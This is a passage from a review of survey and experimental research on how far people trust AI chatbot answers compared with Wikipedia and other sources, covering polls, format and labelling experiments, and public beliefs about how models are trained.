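AP-NORC's middle figure is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures from 100%, so it includes anyone who didn't answer. The three questions also use different wording and cover different groups of people. Even so, nearly half of Americans seem to have little or no trust in AI answers, most of the rest seem to have a moderate amount, and no more than about one in ten seem to have a lot.

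Americans don't trust some other sources much more than they trust AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 16 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care, down from 26 percent in 2024. Part of the distrust of AI may therefore be distrust of information in general, as the wariness view predicts.

Many Americans also doubt that they could catch an AI error. Only 20 percent told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 35 percent expected AI to make it harder to correct false information. People who expect verification to be difficult may not check an answer even when they distrust it.

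YouGov's American poll is also relevant to the machine heuristic. While 47 percent trusted AI to give accurate information, only 32 percent trusted it to make unbiased decisions, and 56 percent did not. If most people assumed that machines have no opinions, the 32 percent figure should be much higher. But the question was about decisions, and someone who wouldn't want a machine to pick job candidates might still trust it to give the age of a bridge without bias.

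### The public or users, "AI" or ChatGPT

Polls of the general public, unlike polls of users, include many people who have never used a chatbot and who tend to say they don't trust it. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) gives both kinds of figure from a single survey, which YouGov carried out in June and July 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 29 percent of respondents said they trusted ChatGPT. Among those who had seen AI-generated answers in their search results, 50 percent said they trusted those answers.

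About 17 percent of people distrusted ChatGPT, 12 points fewer than the 29 percent who trusted it. More than half took no side or didn't know enough to have a view, and no more than 79 percent of people in any country had heard of it. The UK was the only one of the six countries where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. Eighteen percent trusted Google's Gemini and 12 percent trusted Microsoft's Copilot. Most lesser-known brands were trusted by less than 10 percent, mainly because few people recognised them.

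People who trusted the search answers often cited speed and convenience. One wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others said they trusted AI because it draws on so much material. The Reuters Institute describes this as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. A respondent who ticks "somewhat trust" may therefore mean only that the answers are adequate for everyday questions. Many said they check answers about health or politics elsewhere.

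Results can differ greatly even within one country. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults that found far more trust in LLMs than YouGov had. Between 63 and 71 percent trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health. For health information, 67 percent trusted LLMs, compared with 97 percent for experts, 82 percent for online search, 80 percent for friends and family, and 42 percent for newspapers and television. In YouGov's poll, by contrast, TV news was more than 30 points ahead of chatbots.

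The sample probably explains much of this. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and they acknowledge that their respondents are likely to be more comfortable online than the public is. 93 percent of them had used an LLM, compared with 58 percent of people in the UK, according to a 2026 study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. "At least somewhat" is probably also an easier standard to meet than 6 out of 10, and YouGov asked its question several months earlier.

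*KI-generierte Antworten bei der Informationssuche* (Heßler, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,200 people in Germany aged 16 to 69. Of these, 57 percent trusted AI summaries in search engines and 50 percent trusted AI tools such as ChatGPT, while 84 percent trusted ordinary search results. Heßler suggests that people may trust ordinary results more because they feel they are choosing their own sources. The British respondents also trusted search more than LLMs on every topic. Bayerischer Rundfunk, the public broadcaster that ran the German survey, has an interest in the finding that websites like its own are more trusted than AI, although the researchers remarked that trust in AI was higher than many had expected.

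The word "AI" can also bring to mind worries that have little to do with whether its answers are accurate. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, but that more of them expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. Someone who fears for her job may give "AI" a low score and still believe ChatGPT's answer about a bridge.

Survey questions about news are also a poor guide to whether people trust chatbots on encyclopedic facts, because many people don't use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that just 20 percent of people across its international survey trusted news from chatbots. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, described in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 57 percent of American adults said they didn't use AI for news at all.

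### Use, trust and noticed errors

People who use AI more also trust it more in nearly every survey that tests for this link. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Enock and Margetts found that using LLMs at least weekly predicted trust better than age, gender, education or politics did. Regular users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting LLMs, depending on the topic. For example, if 40 percent of other people trust LLMs (odds of 2 to 3), four times those odds is 8 to 3, or about 73 percent.

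One explanation is that people try a chatbot, find that it works and come to trust it. Another is that people who already trust chatbots are the ones who start using them. A single poll can't show which came first, because it measures trust and use at the same time.

The second explanation could produce the whole gap even if using a chatbot had no effect on anyone's trust. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 trust chatbots for news and 800 don't. Suppose 44 of the 200 and 56 of the 800 start using one. Then 44 percent of the 100 users trust chatbots, compared with 156 of the 900 non-users, or about 17 percent. These are the Reuters Institute's percentages. The Reuters Institute leans towards this explanation for news because asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice, whereas people on social media come across news by accident.

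A third possibility is that some other trait leads people both to use chatbots and to trust them. Hoem and Ervik found that people generally inclined to trust new technology had more confidence in ChatGPT, and such people presumably also try new tools sooner. Users who have a bad experience may also stop using chatbots, leaving a more satisfied group of users in later polls. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or give chatbots to a randomly chosen group and compare its trust with everyone else's.

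YouGov's British figures suggest that experience with AI does not simply build trust. Among people who used AI for fact-finding, 23 percent said they encountered hallucinations very or fairly often, and 17 percent had never noticed one. Among daily users, those figures were 33 percent and 11 percent. People who often noticed errors trusted chatbots less, with 21 percent rating their trust at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35 percent of those who noticed errors rarely or never.

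Daily users notice more errors, and people who notice errors tend to trust chatbots less, but daily users still trust chatbots more than other people do. Perhaps the many answers that seem right outweigh the few that are obviously wrong, or perhaps these users were more trusting to begin with. Distrust may also lead people to notice errors, because suspicious users check more answers. Someone who has never noticed an error may have received very few, or may have believed them all and so let them persist. YouGov's question doesn't separate these two cases.

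Noticing mistakes doesn't seem to make people think chatbots are useless. According to Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 42 percent of people who used AI for searching in 2025 had received false or invented information at some point, but 73 percent found the results helpful. In Britain, 52 percent of people who had seen AI summaries found them useful and 32 percent did not (Pheby, 2025, *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?*).

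People can rely on AI answers without saying they trust them much. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60 percent of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more if the first is easier to reach. This may already be happening to Wikipedia. In Heßler's survey, 29 percent of Germans who used AI for information said they had used Wikipedia less since AI tools became widely available, while 10 percent had used it more. Fewer said they had cut back on each of the nine other kinds of site or app in the question. The survey didn't cover whether these people trusted Wikipedia less than before.

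## What happens when the same text appears as a chatbot answer and as an article

Polls can't show whether people who distrust chatbots also disbelieve a specific answer they get from one. To find out, researchers have to show people a text and ask how credible it is.

Several teams have shown the same text to different groups of people, telling each group that it came from a different source. Real chatbot answers and Wikipedia articles differ in wording, length and accuracy, so readers who rated one higher might simply prefer the better text. The teams assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be much alike, and a large difference between their ratings most likely comes from the presentation.

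### General knowledge with planted errors

Anderl and colleagues ran two experiments in June and October 2023, with 1,222 participants in the UK. One group read screenshots of Wikipedia articles in which the researchers had replaced the text. Another watched screen recordings of a user asking ChatGPT a question and ChatGPT typing out the answer. A third watched videos of someone asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a question and Alexa answering aloud. The answers had the same content in all three groups.

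The first experiment used six questions, including how many people died when the Titanic sank, what appendicitis is, and what to do on meeting a wolf. The researchers wrote accurate answers by shortening Wikipedia articles and other reliable texts, then made a flawed version of each with two to four errors. Some errors were factual. Others contradicted something else in the same answer, so a reader could notice them without knowing the subject. For example, the flawed answer on wolves correctly recommended making loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing you. Everyone received three accurate and three flawed answers, and the researchers swapped the two sets for about half the participants so that an easy topic couldn't distort the comparison.

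After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. They rated accurate answers higher, but the apparent source also affected the ratings (F(2, 550) = 32.10, p < .001). The source accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors in the analysis. In the second experiment, which used four of the six questions, the effect was weaker but still clear, at about 3 percent (F(2, 659) = 10.25, p < .001). Anderl and colleagues conclude that people find text more credible from ChatGPT than from a static page, mainly because they are worse at telling flawed answers from accurate ones when the answers come from ChatGPT.

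The evidence for that last point is stronger for Alexa than for ChatGPT. The table compares discernment, the gap between the ratings of accurate and flawed answers, between each pair of formats. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Formats compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
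|---|---|---|
| Alexa and encyclopedia | Worse with Alexa (p < .001) | Worse with Alexa (p = .008) |
| ChatGPT and encyclopedia | No significant difference (p = .212) | Worse with ChatGPT (p = .029) |
| Alexa and ChatGPT | Worse with Alexa (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |

The finding that matters most here, that people discern errors less well in a ChatGPT answer than in an encyclopedia entry, was significant in only one of the two experiments, which the paper's opening summary doesn't mention. The two results are compatible, since a small but real effect can easily be significant in one experiment and not in another. The choice of questions doesn't obviously explain the difference. The researchers dropped two questions, and on one of them, about the number of bones in the human body, the ChatGPT and Alexa groups had rated the flawed answer slightly higher than the accurate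 one. Dropping that question should, if anything, have made the gap between ChatGPT and the encyclopedia harder to find. Still, a p-value of .029 from one experiment with four questions is modest evidence.

The second experiment also tested whether brand names mattered. Half the participants saw an unbranded encyclopedia page, chatbot or voice assistant instead of the branded versions. Removing the brands made practically no difference to their ratings (p = .973) and didn't change the effect of the format, so people weren't just reacting to the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. However, readers could still recognise the unbranded chatbot as a chatbot, so this comparison can't show what would happen if they didn't know that a machine had written the answer. It also doesn't show how readers feel about volunteer editors, since they may not think of them when they see a generic encyclopedia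 page.

At the end, participants rated how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general. They rated online encyclopedias highest, and their ratings of chatbots and voice assistants didn't differ significantly. Yet they had found flawed text more credible when it appeared to come from a chatbot or voice assistant. Anderl and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the participants had just read several flawed answers, which may have affected their ratings.

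The reason for the effect is less certain. Participants in the first experiment rated how much it felt like dealing with an intelligent being, giving ChatGPT an average of 3.72 and the encyclopedia 2.49 on a seven-point scale. Those who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible, which fits the idea that readers apply the norms of human conversation to a chatbot. But most of the direct effect of the format remained after the researchers accounted for this feeling, enjoyment and ease of reading. They suggest that these influences may have cancelled one another out. They also warn that none of this establishes a cause, because they varied only the format and not the feeling.

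Anderl and colleagues excluded 94 people, about 7 percent of those recruited, who said they had looked up facts online during the experiments. The share was similar for all three formats, so there is no sign that a chatbot format discourages people from checking, although with so few checkers only a large difference would have shown up. Because of this exclusion, the main results describe people who judged the text without checking it elsewhere.

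### False health claims as an article, a chat and a forum post

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero compared health claims in a ChatGPT conversation, an online news article and a discussion forum post. The forum post helps separate the effect of a conversational format from the effect of believing that machines are objective, because a forum also looks like conversation but isn't a machine. If that belief led people to accept more false claims from the chatbot, the forum post shouldn't have the same effect.

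The 405 participants in Poland each read four short texts in one of the formats. Two texts, which were true according to a fact-checking service, said that soaking the feet in warm water can help with a fever and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. Of the other two, one promoted drinking one's own urine as a treatment and one claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

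| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 3.17 − 2.17 = 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 3.09 − 2.56 = 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.20 − 2.83 = 0.37 |

Discernment was about half as large in the chatbot format as in the article format, a drop of 0.47 points. Higher ratings of the false texts accounted for 0.39 points of the drop, and lower ratings of the true texts for the other 0.08. Format had a clear effect on the ratings of false texts (F(2, 402) = 18.97, p < .001) but no detectable effect on the ratings of true ones (p = .514). Averaged over all four texts, ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the article (p = .199), so a study that reported only this average would have missed the drop in discernment.

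A difference of 0.39 points is a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the chatbot version would rate the false texts higher than a randomly chosen reader of the article about 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The average rating of the false texts was below the neutral point in every format, so participants tended to disbelieve them, though less strongly in a chat.

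The forum produced the highest ratings for false claims, significantly above the chatbot's (p = .032). This is hard to explain by the machine heuristic, and it counts against the idea that people turn to chatbots because they distrust what ordinary people write. The username suggesting medical expertise may have raised the forum's ratings, as may the voting buttons, which could have suggested that other readers approved. People could also believe a forum post with one visible author and still be suspicious of a Wikipedia article that dozens of strangers may have written together, as the readers of the mock health site "Healthpedia" were.

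Something about the article seems to have made readers more critical of false claims in particular. Unlike the chat, it had a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have made it look like the kind of web page people have learned to distrust. But general distrust of web articles should also have lowered the ratings of the true texts, and those were about the same in all three formats. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that an article encourages people to think about the content, while a conversation encourages them to go by how fluent and coherent it sounds. They didn't measure how carefully anyone read, so this is a guess.

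Frequent users of language models were no more inclined to believe the texts in the chatbot format than people who rarely used them (the correlation was 0.01). But in polls, frequent users report considerably more trust in chatbots. Perhaps experience with chatbots changes what people say about them in general without affecting how they judge a given answer. However, only 146 people saw the chatbot version, most of the sample came from a university's participant pool, and 80 percent were women, so the experiment could have missed a modest link.

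### Text without errors

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict both of these studies. Its 606 English-speaking participants each saw four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, in one of three settings: ChatGPT's interface, a Wikipedia page, or plain text with no branding. The setting made no detectable difference to their ratings. On a five-point scale, the median for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three settings, and the medians for competence ranged from 4.25 to 4.33.

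The result probably differs mainly because these texts contained no planted errors. Huschens and colleagues took half of them from the introductions to Wikipedia articles and had ChatGPT write the other half. They checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major mistakes. In the Polish experiment, the format had no detectable effect on true texts either. If a chat mostly makes people less critical of claims they would otherwise have doubted, it should make little difference to how they judge an accurate paragraph about Canada. The ratings were also already above 4 out of 5, so no format could have raised them much.

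Anderl and colleagues offer another explanation, that Huschens and colleagues made the conversation less noticeable by showing still images. Participants in Anderl's experiments watched ChatGPT type out the answer. This difference may have contributed, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found a clear effect on false texts, so movement on the screen doesn't seem to be necessary for an effect.

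Huschens and colleagues see a danger in their result because, they argue, people failed to distinguish the output of an error-prone system from text that humans had written and curated. But the texts in the experiment contained no errors for participants to catch. Participants were right to rate a chatbot's paragraph the same as an equally accurate one from Wikipedia, and the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

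Huschens and colleagues did find differences when they compared the texts by author instead of by setting. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer, with a median of 4.5 against 4.33 for the Wikipedia introductions, and as somewhat more engaging, but not as significantly more competent or trustworthy. They also read ChatGPT's texts about 5 percent faster for their length and made no more mistakes on questions about the content.

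*From complexity to clarity* reports a similar pattern for summaries of scientific papers. Readers found simple summaries by an OpenAI model much clearer than the originals from the journal *PNAS*, but only marginally more credible (p = .099), and they thought the simpler texts less intelligent. Good prose therefore seems to be a weaker reason for believing chatbots than one might expect, at least when the information is right. Neither study tested whether clear prose makes false statements harder to notice, which matters more for whether errors survive.

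### "AI-generated" labels

In another group of experiments, everyone reads the same text in the same format, but only some readers are told that AI wrote it. More often than not, this label makes them believe the text less or makes no difference. It should make them believe the text more if people generally assumed that machines are more accurate.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from an address-based panel in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced people's interest in the policy, but not their support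 for it.

Much of this penalty may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Before showing participants the article, Wang and colleagues gave a random half of them a short introduction to the technology. This reduced the label's penalty by 0.16 points, although the researchers had expected it to increase the penalty. Combined with the average effect, this implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points for people without the introduction and 0.08 for people with it. A survey they cite found that only 58 percent of people in the UK had heard of ChatGPT in 2024. The same label might have less effect now that chatbots are common.

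Readers may also take a label to mean more than it does. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work without supervision. In Long, Oyewole and colleagues' *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants, people found a message less credible and retained 17 percent less of its information when told at the start that AI had written it. Labels on AI-generated images also reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) calls the general problem a "transparency dilemma", since disclosing the use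 of AI can make readers trust a publisher less.

Other experiments found no penalty. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written the argument, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Although 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or how much it changed their minds. The word "expert" may have offset any suspicion of AI. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, labels made almost no difference to the ratings of accurate or inaccurate texts. For example, inaccurate commercial content averaged 3.72 with a label and 3.70 without one.

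In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health in the style of the social network Weibo, half of them false. A red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points out of 5 but raised that of the false ones. Lin and Zhang think the label made false claims seem objective, as the machine heuristic predicts, but made true explanations seem cold and less expert.

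A simpler possible explanation is that the notice merely made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had used an earlier test to pick true posts that people found credible and false posts that they found fairly hard to believe, so less certain readers would have rated the true posts lower and the false posts higher. On either explanation, the notice made people worse at telling true posts from false ones, the opposite of what such labels are for. However, this is one study, and the other experiments here didn't find the same pattern.

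### Why a label can lower belief when a chat raises it

The label experiments and the format experiments need not contradict each other, because they change different things. An AI label changes who readers think wrote the text. Without it, most people who see a news page presumably assume that a journalist wrote it. With the label, they attribute it to a machine they may know little about, but the page still looks like a news article and they read it as one. In a chat window, readers also see that a machine is the author, but the text becomes a reply to somebody's question. The effect of a chatbot format therefore combines the effects of the machine author and the conversation, which can work in opposite directions.

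In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the source and the format separately. People rated the same information as less credible from a chatbot than from a scientist, but as more credible in an unfolding chat than in a static layout.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects might add up. In the Polish experiment, readers rated false texts 0.39 points higher in the chat, even though they could see that the answers came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's name alone lowered those ratings by 0.16 points, as it did in the British experiment, the conversation must have raised them by about 0.55 points. The two experiments used different people, topics and questions, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that readers can be prejudiced against AI authors and still believe a false statement more when they read it in a chat.

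This also helps to explain the polls. Polls that ask about "AI" or "ChatGPT" give people only the name, much as a label does, and the name tends to make them cautious. Someone reading a chatbot's reply also sees the conversation. A warning that AI wrote the answer won't necessarily correct for the conversation's effect, since it may lower belief in accurate answers as much as in false ones.

### How far the mock-ups resemble real use

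All participants in the format experiments looked at screenshots, recordings or videos of answers to questions they had neither chosen nor asked. Anderl and colleagues think real conversations would make the effect stronger, because people would feel more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being. That is plausible, but real users can also ask the chatbot for its source, object to something odd or look elsewhere, and they may be more careful when the answer matters to them. Trust does seem to affect results when people have to find an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to get the question right.

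These experiments also removed most of Wikipedia's advantages. Readers can't open a footnote, the talk page or the edit history from a screenshot, and Huschens and colleagues removed the links and references from the text. The experiments can show whether an encyclopedia's appearance affects belief, but not how much its tools help a reader who has doubts. The Polish study didn't include an encyclopedia, so its evidence about Wikipedia is indirect.

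All three studies used few texts. Anderl's experiments used six and then four, and the other two studies used four each. Adding more participants doesn't solve this, because the results could still depend on peculiarities of the texts. The odd ratings for the question about bones suggest that an answer's content can matter a good deal.

The chatbot interfaces are dated too. Anderl and colleagues recorded ChatGPT in March 2023, and Huschens and colleagues used a version from the same month. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which could make readers more critical. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a data-analysis chatbot's incorrect statements as less accurate when the chatbot cited the basis for them than when it gave no explanation. But those citations made the steps of the analysis easier to follow, and links that few people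 open may not help as much.

The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which combined 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, participants rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than in earlier ones. People may have become less suspicious of AI, the models may write better, or both.

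The planted errors were also easier to catch than many real ones. Some contradicted the sentence next to them, and the false health claims, like the false items in most studies of news, came from a fact-checking service. The false date for the Kelmouth bridge contradicts nothing around it, so a reader who doesn't already know the right year can't spot it from the text alone, in either a chat or an encyclopedia. Participants also rated each text as a whole and didn't have to identify the error, so a low rating doesn't prove that they found it.

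## What people assume about how AI models are trained

A reader who can't tell from the text whether the Kelmouth bridge opened in 1878 or 1887 may rely on what she believes about where the text came from. If most users thought someone had checked the facts before the model learned them, that would strongly support the over-trust view.

No pollster appears to have asked the public directly whether anyone vets the text that chatbots learn from. Researchers have asked about related beliefs, such as what happens after a user types a question, how good a chatbot's sources are and how often it makes mistakes. They found that many people misunderstand how chatbots work, but it is much less clear that people think somebody has checked the facts.

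### What people think happens when they ask a question

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked Americans what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. Forty-five percent thought the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person could choose only one answer, at most 34 percent chose a correct one, and fewer if some said they didn't know.

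A language model has no stored answer to look up, as a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database" explains in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI. By contrast, a railway website looks up departure times in a database, and many older customer-service chatbots followed scripts.

Many chatbots now also search the web, so some of Searchlight's respondents may have chosen the database because it was closest to what they had seen chatbots do. They would still be wrong to expect an exact answer. The card warns that what the model writes and what it finds online "do not necessarily correspond".

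In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), 19 ChatGPT users explained, partly by drawing, how they thought the chatbot produces a reply. Four thought of it as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight pictured a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database taken from it, and combines what it finds. Six described a single trained model that generates the reply word by word, partly at random, which the researchers call the "stochastic parrot" picture. All six had technical backgrounds.

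Two of the eight people who thought the AI searches for answers also described something closer to curation. One expected rules that match keywords to databases, and the other assumed that humans helped generate the replies.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what the company does with users' messages. Eight participants thought the company uses them to judge how satisfied people were, so that later answers resemble the ones users liked. Some expected the system to reuse a well-rated answer when somebody asked a similar question, and one thought human reviewers might decide which answers were good enough to reuse. People who believe this will probably expect mistakes to disappear as more people use the chatbot. The process they describe resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that training adjusts the model's weights and doesn't store approved answers.

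More recent interviews have found similar assumptions. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that American women who used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health often assumed the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend visit to a city. The students most often pictured Copilot as a search engine, and thought it chose its results by popularity.

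Many of the students expected a question to get the same answer on another day, as long as the sources hadn't changed. A model may give 1878 one day and 1887 the next, but a user who expects a fixed answer has no reason to ask twice and find this out. When Copilot didn't return what they were looking for, the students frequently blamed their own wording. This could also hide errors, since someone who thinks they worded a question badly is unlikely to report the answer as wrong.

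Rules for using AI can give a similar impression. Lin examined academic publishers' policies and found, for example, that SAGE warns authors that models may reproduce large chunks of existing text without citing it. This does happen, but Lin argues that stressing it makes the model sound like a lookup table and draws attention away from more common failures, such as uncredited paraphrase.

### Whether people think anyone checked the facts

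People mostly encounter databases as records that an organisation keeps and is responsible for, such as a library catalogue or a list of bank transactions. If ChatGPT looked up exact answers in a database like this, somebody must have entered the date of the bridge, and a mistake would be an error in one record. A script implies human authorship even more strongly, since a person would have had to write each reply. All this is an inference, because neither of the two answers in Searchlight's survey covers who fills the database or writes the script, or whether anyone checks the contents.

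When people explain in more detail where they think AI answers come from, the source often sounds more like a copy of the internet than a checked collection. The searchers in Zhang's interviews looked through the web or a database taken from it, and a search engine that ranks pages by popularity doesn't vet them. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports interviews with people in the US and India who used chatbots at least once a week. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. Others thought chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". A library sounds more respectable than YouTube, but people don't expect librarians to have checked every book.

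Some of these interviewees trusted chatbots because they combine many sources. One used the AI search tool Perplexity to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels, and some assumed that an answer with links to different viewpoints must be neutral. They didn't need to believe that anyone had checked each source. Other interviewees worried about bias, and one didn't know where the information came from.

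Links can also make an answer seem to rest on checked material. Most of CNTI's interviewees assumed that a chatbot's answer accurately reflected any source it cited. The students who used Copilot's browser found answers more trustworthy when they came with citations. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found a case where this trust would have been misplaced. Copilot listed Which? as a source for its answer to a travel question but ignored its advice in favour of other research.

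Which? also came closest to asking the public about the quality of a chatbot's sources. In its September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults, 34 percent believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. They may have been thinking of the web pages that chatbots link to rather than training data, but those pages aren't always authoritative either. When Which? tested six AI tools, Google's AI summary used a three-year-old Reddit thread to say when to book flights, and ChatGPT pointed to Reddit in its answer on whether vaping is worse than smoking.

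Most users don't think the tools are neutral either. Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports that, in the same survey, 30 percent of people who use AI to search thought the tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent, 55 percent thought so only to some extent or not at all, and 14 percent didn't know. Yet 47 percent of these users trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, so at least 17 percent trusted the results that much without being as confident that the tools were neutral. Presumably they had some other reason, such as finding the answers useful.

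Most people also know that chatbots make mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). A majority said that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes up things that don't exist and says things that experts wouldn't agree with. Only 11 percent found its results very trustworthy. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which makes AI products but would hardly gain from exaggerating these figures. A bigger problem is that respondents first read a definition of generative AI as something that creates new content from patterns in existing data, which may have steered some of them away from thinking of it as a database.

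People who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can still expect it to make mistakes. If the Searchlight and Google surveys both describe Americans accurately, at least 15 percent (45 + 70 − 100) think both that ChatGPT looks up exact answers and that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. These people may imagine a database with gaps or old entries. Many of CNTI's interviewees worried that chatbots rely on outdated or partial information. Someone with this worry will be careful about yesterday's football results, but may see no reason to doubt the opening year of an old bridge.

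Many people have no settled view. Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025), in *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, tested what 4,320 people in seven countries knew about AI in the summer of 2023. Respondents marked statements as true or false, or said they didn't know. On average, they got 3.5 out of six right on how AI works and 1.5 out of three on the quality of the information it provides, and "I don't know" was a common answer. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.20), which suggests that a person can know roughly how a model works without seeing what this means for its answers.

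In countries where users knew less about the quality of AI information, they tended to trust it more. Among people who used ChatGPT to look up science, those in Taiwan on average got 1.0 of the three statements about quality right and rated their trust in generative AI at 4.1 out of 5. Those in Israel got 2.2 right and rated their trust at 3.4, and the Danish figures were almost the same. This is what one would expect if ignorance of the technology's limits encourages trust, but some of these national groups had only about 20 people, and the countries differ in many other ways.

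### Who people think controls the content

People may also trust a source because they think somebody controls what gets into it. Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, found signs of this in the focus groups whose members were sceptical of ChatGPT's answers. The study consisted of five focus groups and one interview, with 14 participants in all, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen, co-researchers examine trust levels of ChatGPT-generated content*. When participants decided whether to trust an online source, they cared most about whether someone or something seemed to filter the information before it reached them (perceived gatekeeping) and whether the information seemed complete. Not all participants trusted ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia.

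Participants' reasons for liking the two older sources had some bearing on control. They liked Wikipedia's open editing. They also liked Google's labels on advertisements, which they saw as an attempt at transparency, Penn State reports. They liked ChatGPT for its conversation, which has nothing to do with who checked the facts. If they had assumed that OpenAI vets its training data, that would have been an obvious reason to give for trusting the chatbot.

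Fourteen people are too few to show what the public assumes, but their answers are weak evidence against the idea that users imagine a careful curator. Imagining one might not affect trust much anyway, since adding a doctor to the crowd-written "Healthpedia" articles didn't raise readers' trust.

### Whether beliefs about training data change trust

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether people trust a system more when its training data look good. They showed 430 people a made-up program called Emotion Reader AI and told them it had learned to recognise facial expressions from nearly 10,000 photographs labelled by volunteers. Each participant saw a sample of the labelled faces, in which either all the labels were right or half were wrong. Participants then rated how credible the training data were.

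After that, some participants saw the program classify two Black and two white faces correctly. Others saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong, and the rest saw no results. Everyone then answered questions about three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a stated willingness to act on its output.

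The accurate labels raised the data's credibility rating by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.21 points more cognitive trust, so the labels added about 3.15 × 0.21 = 0.66 points through credibility. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for affective trust and 2.0 for behavioural trust. Chen and Sundar assigned the labels at random but couldn't assign participants' beliefs about credibility, so the link between credibility and trust is only a correlation.

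According to the paper's abstract, credible data did not increase trust when the system showed bias, but this is true only of cognitive trust. The table shows how many points accurate labels added to trust through their effect on credibility, among participants who had watched a crowd worker do the labelling.

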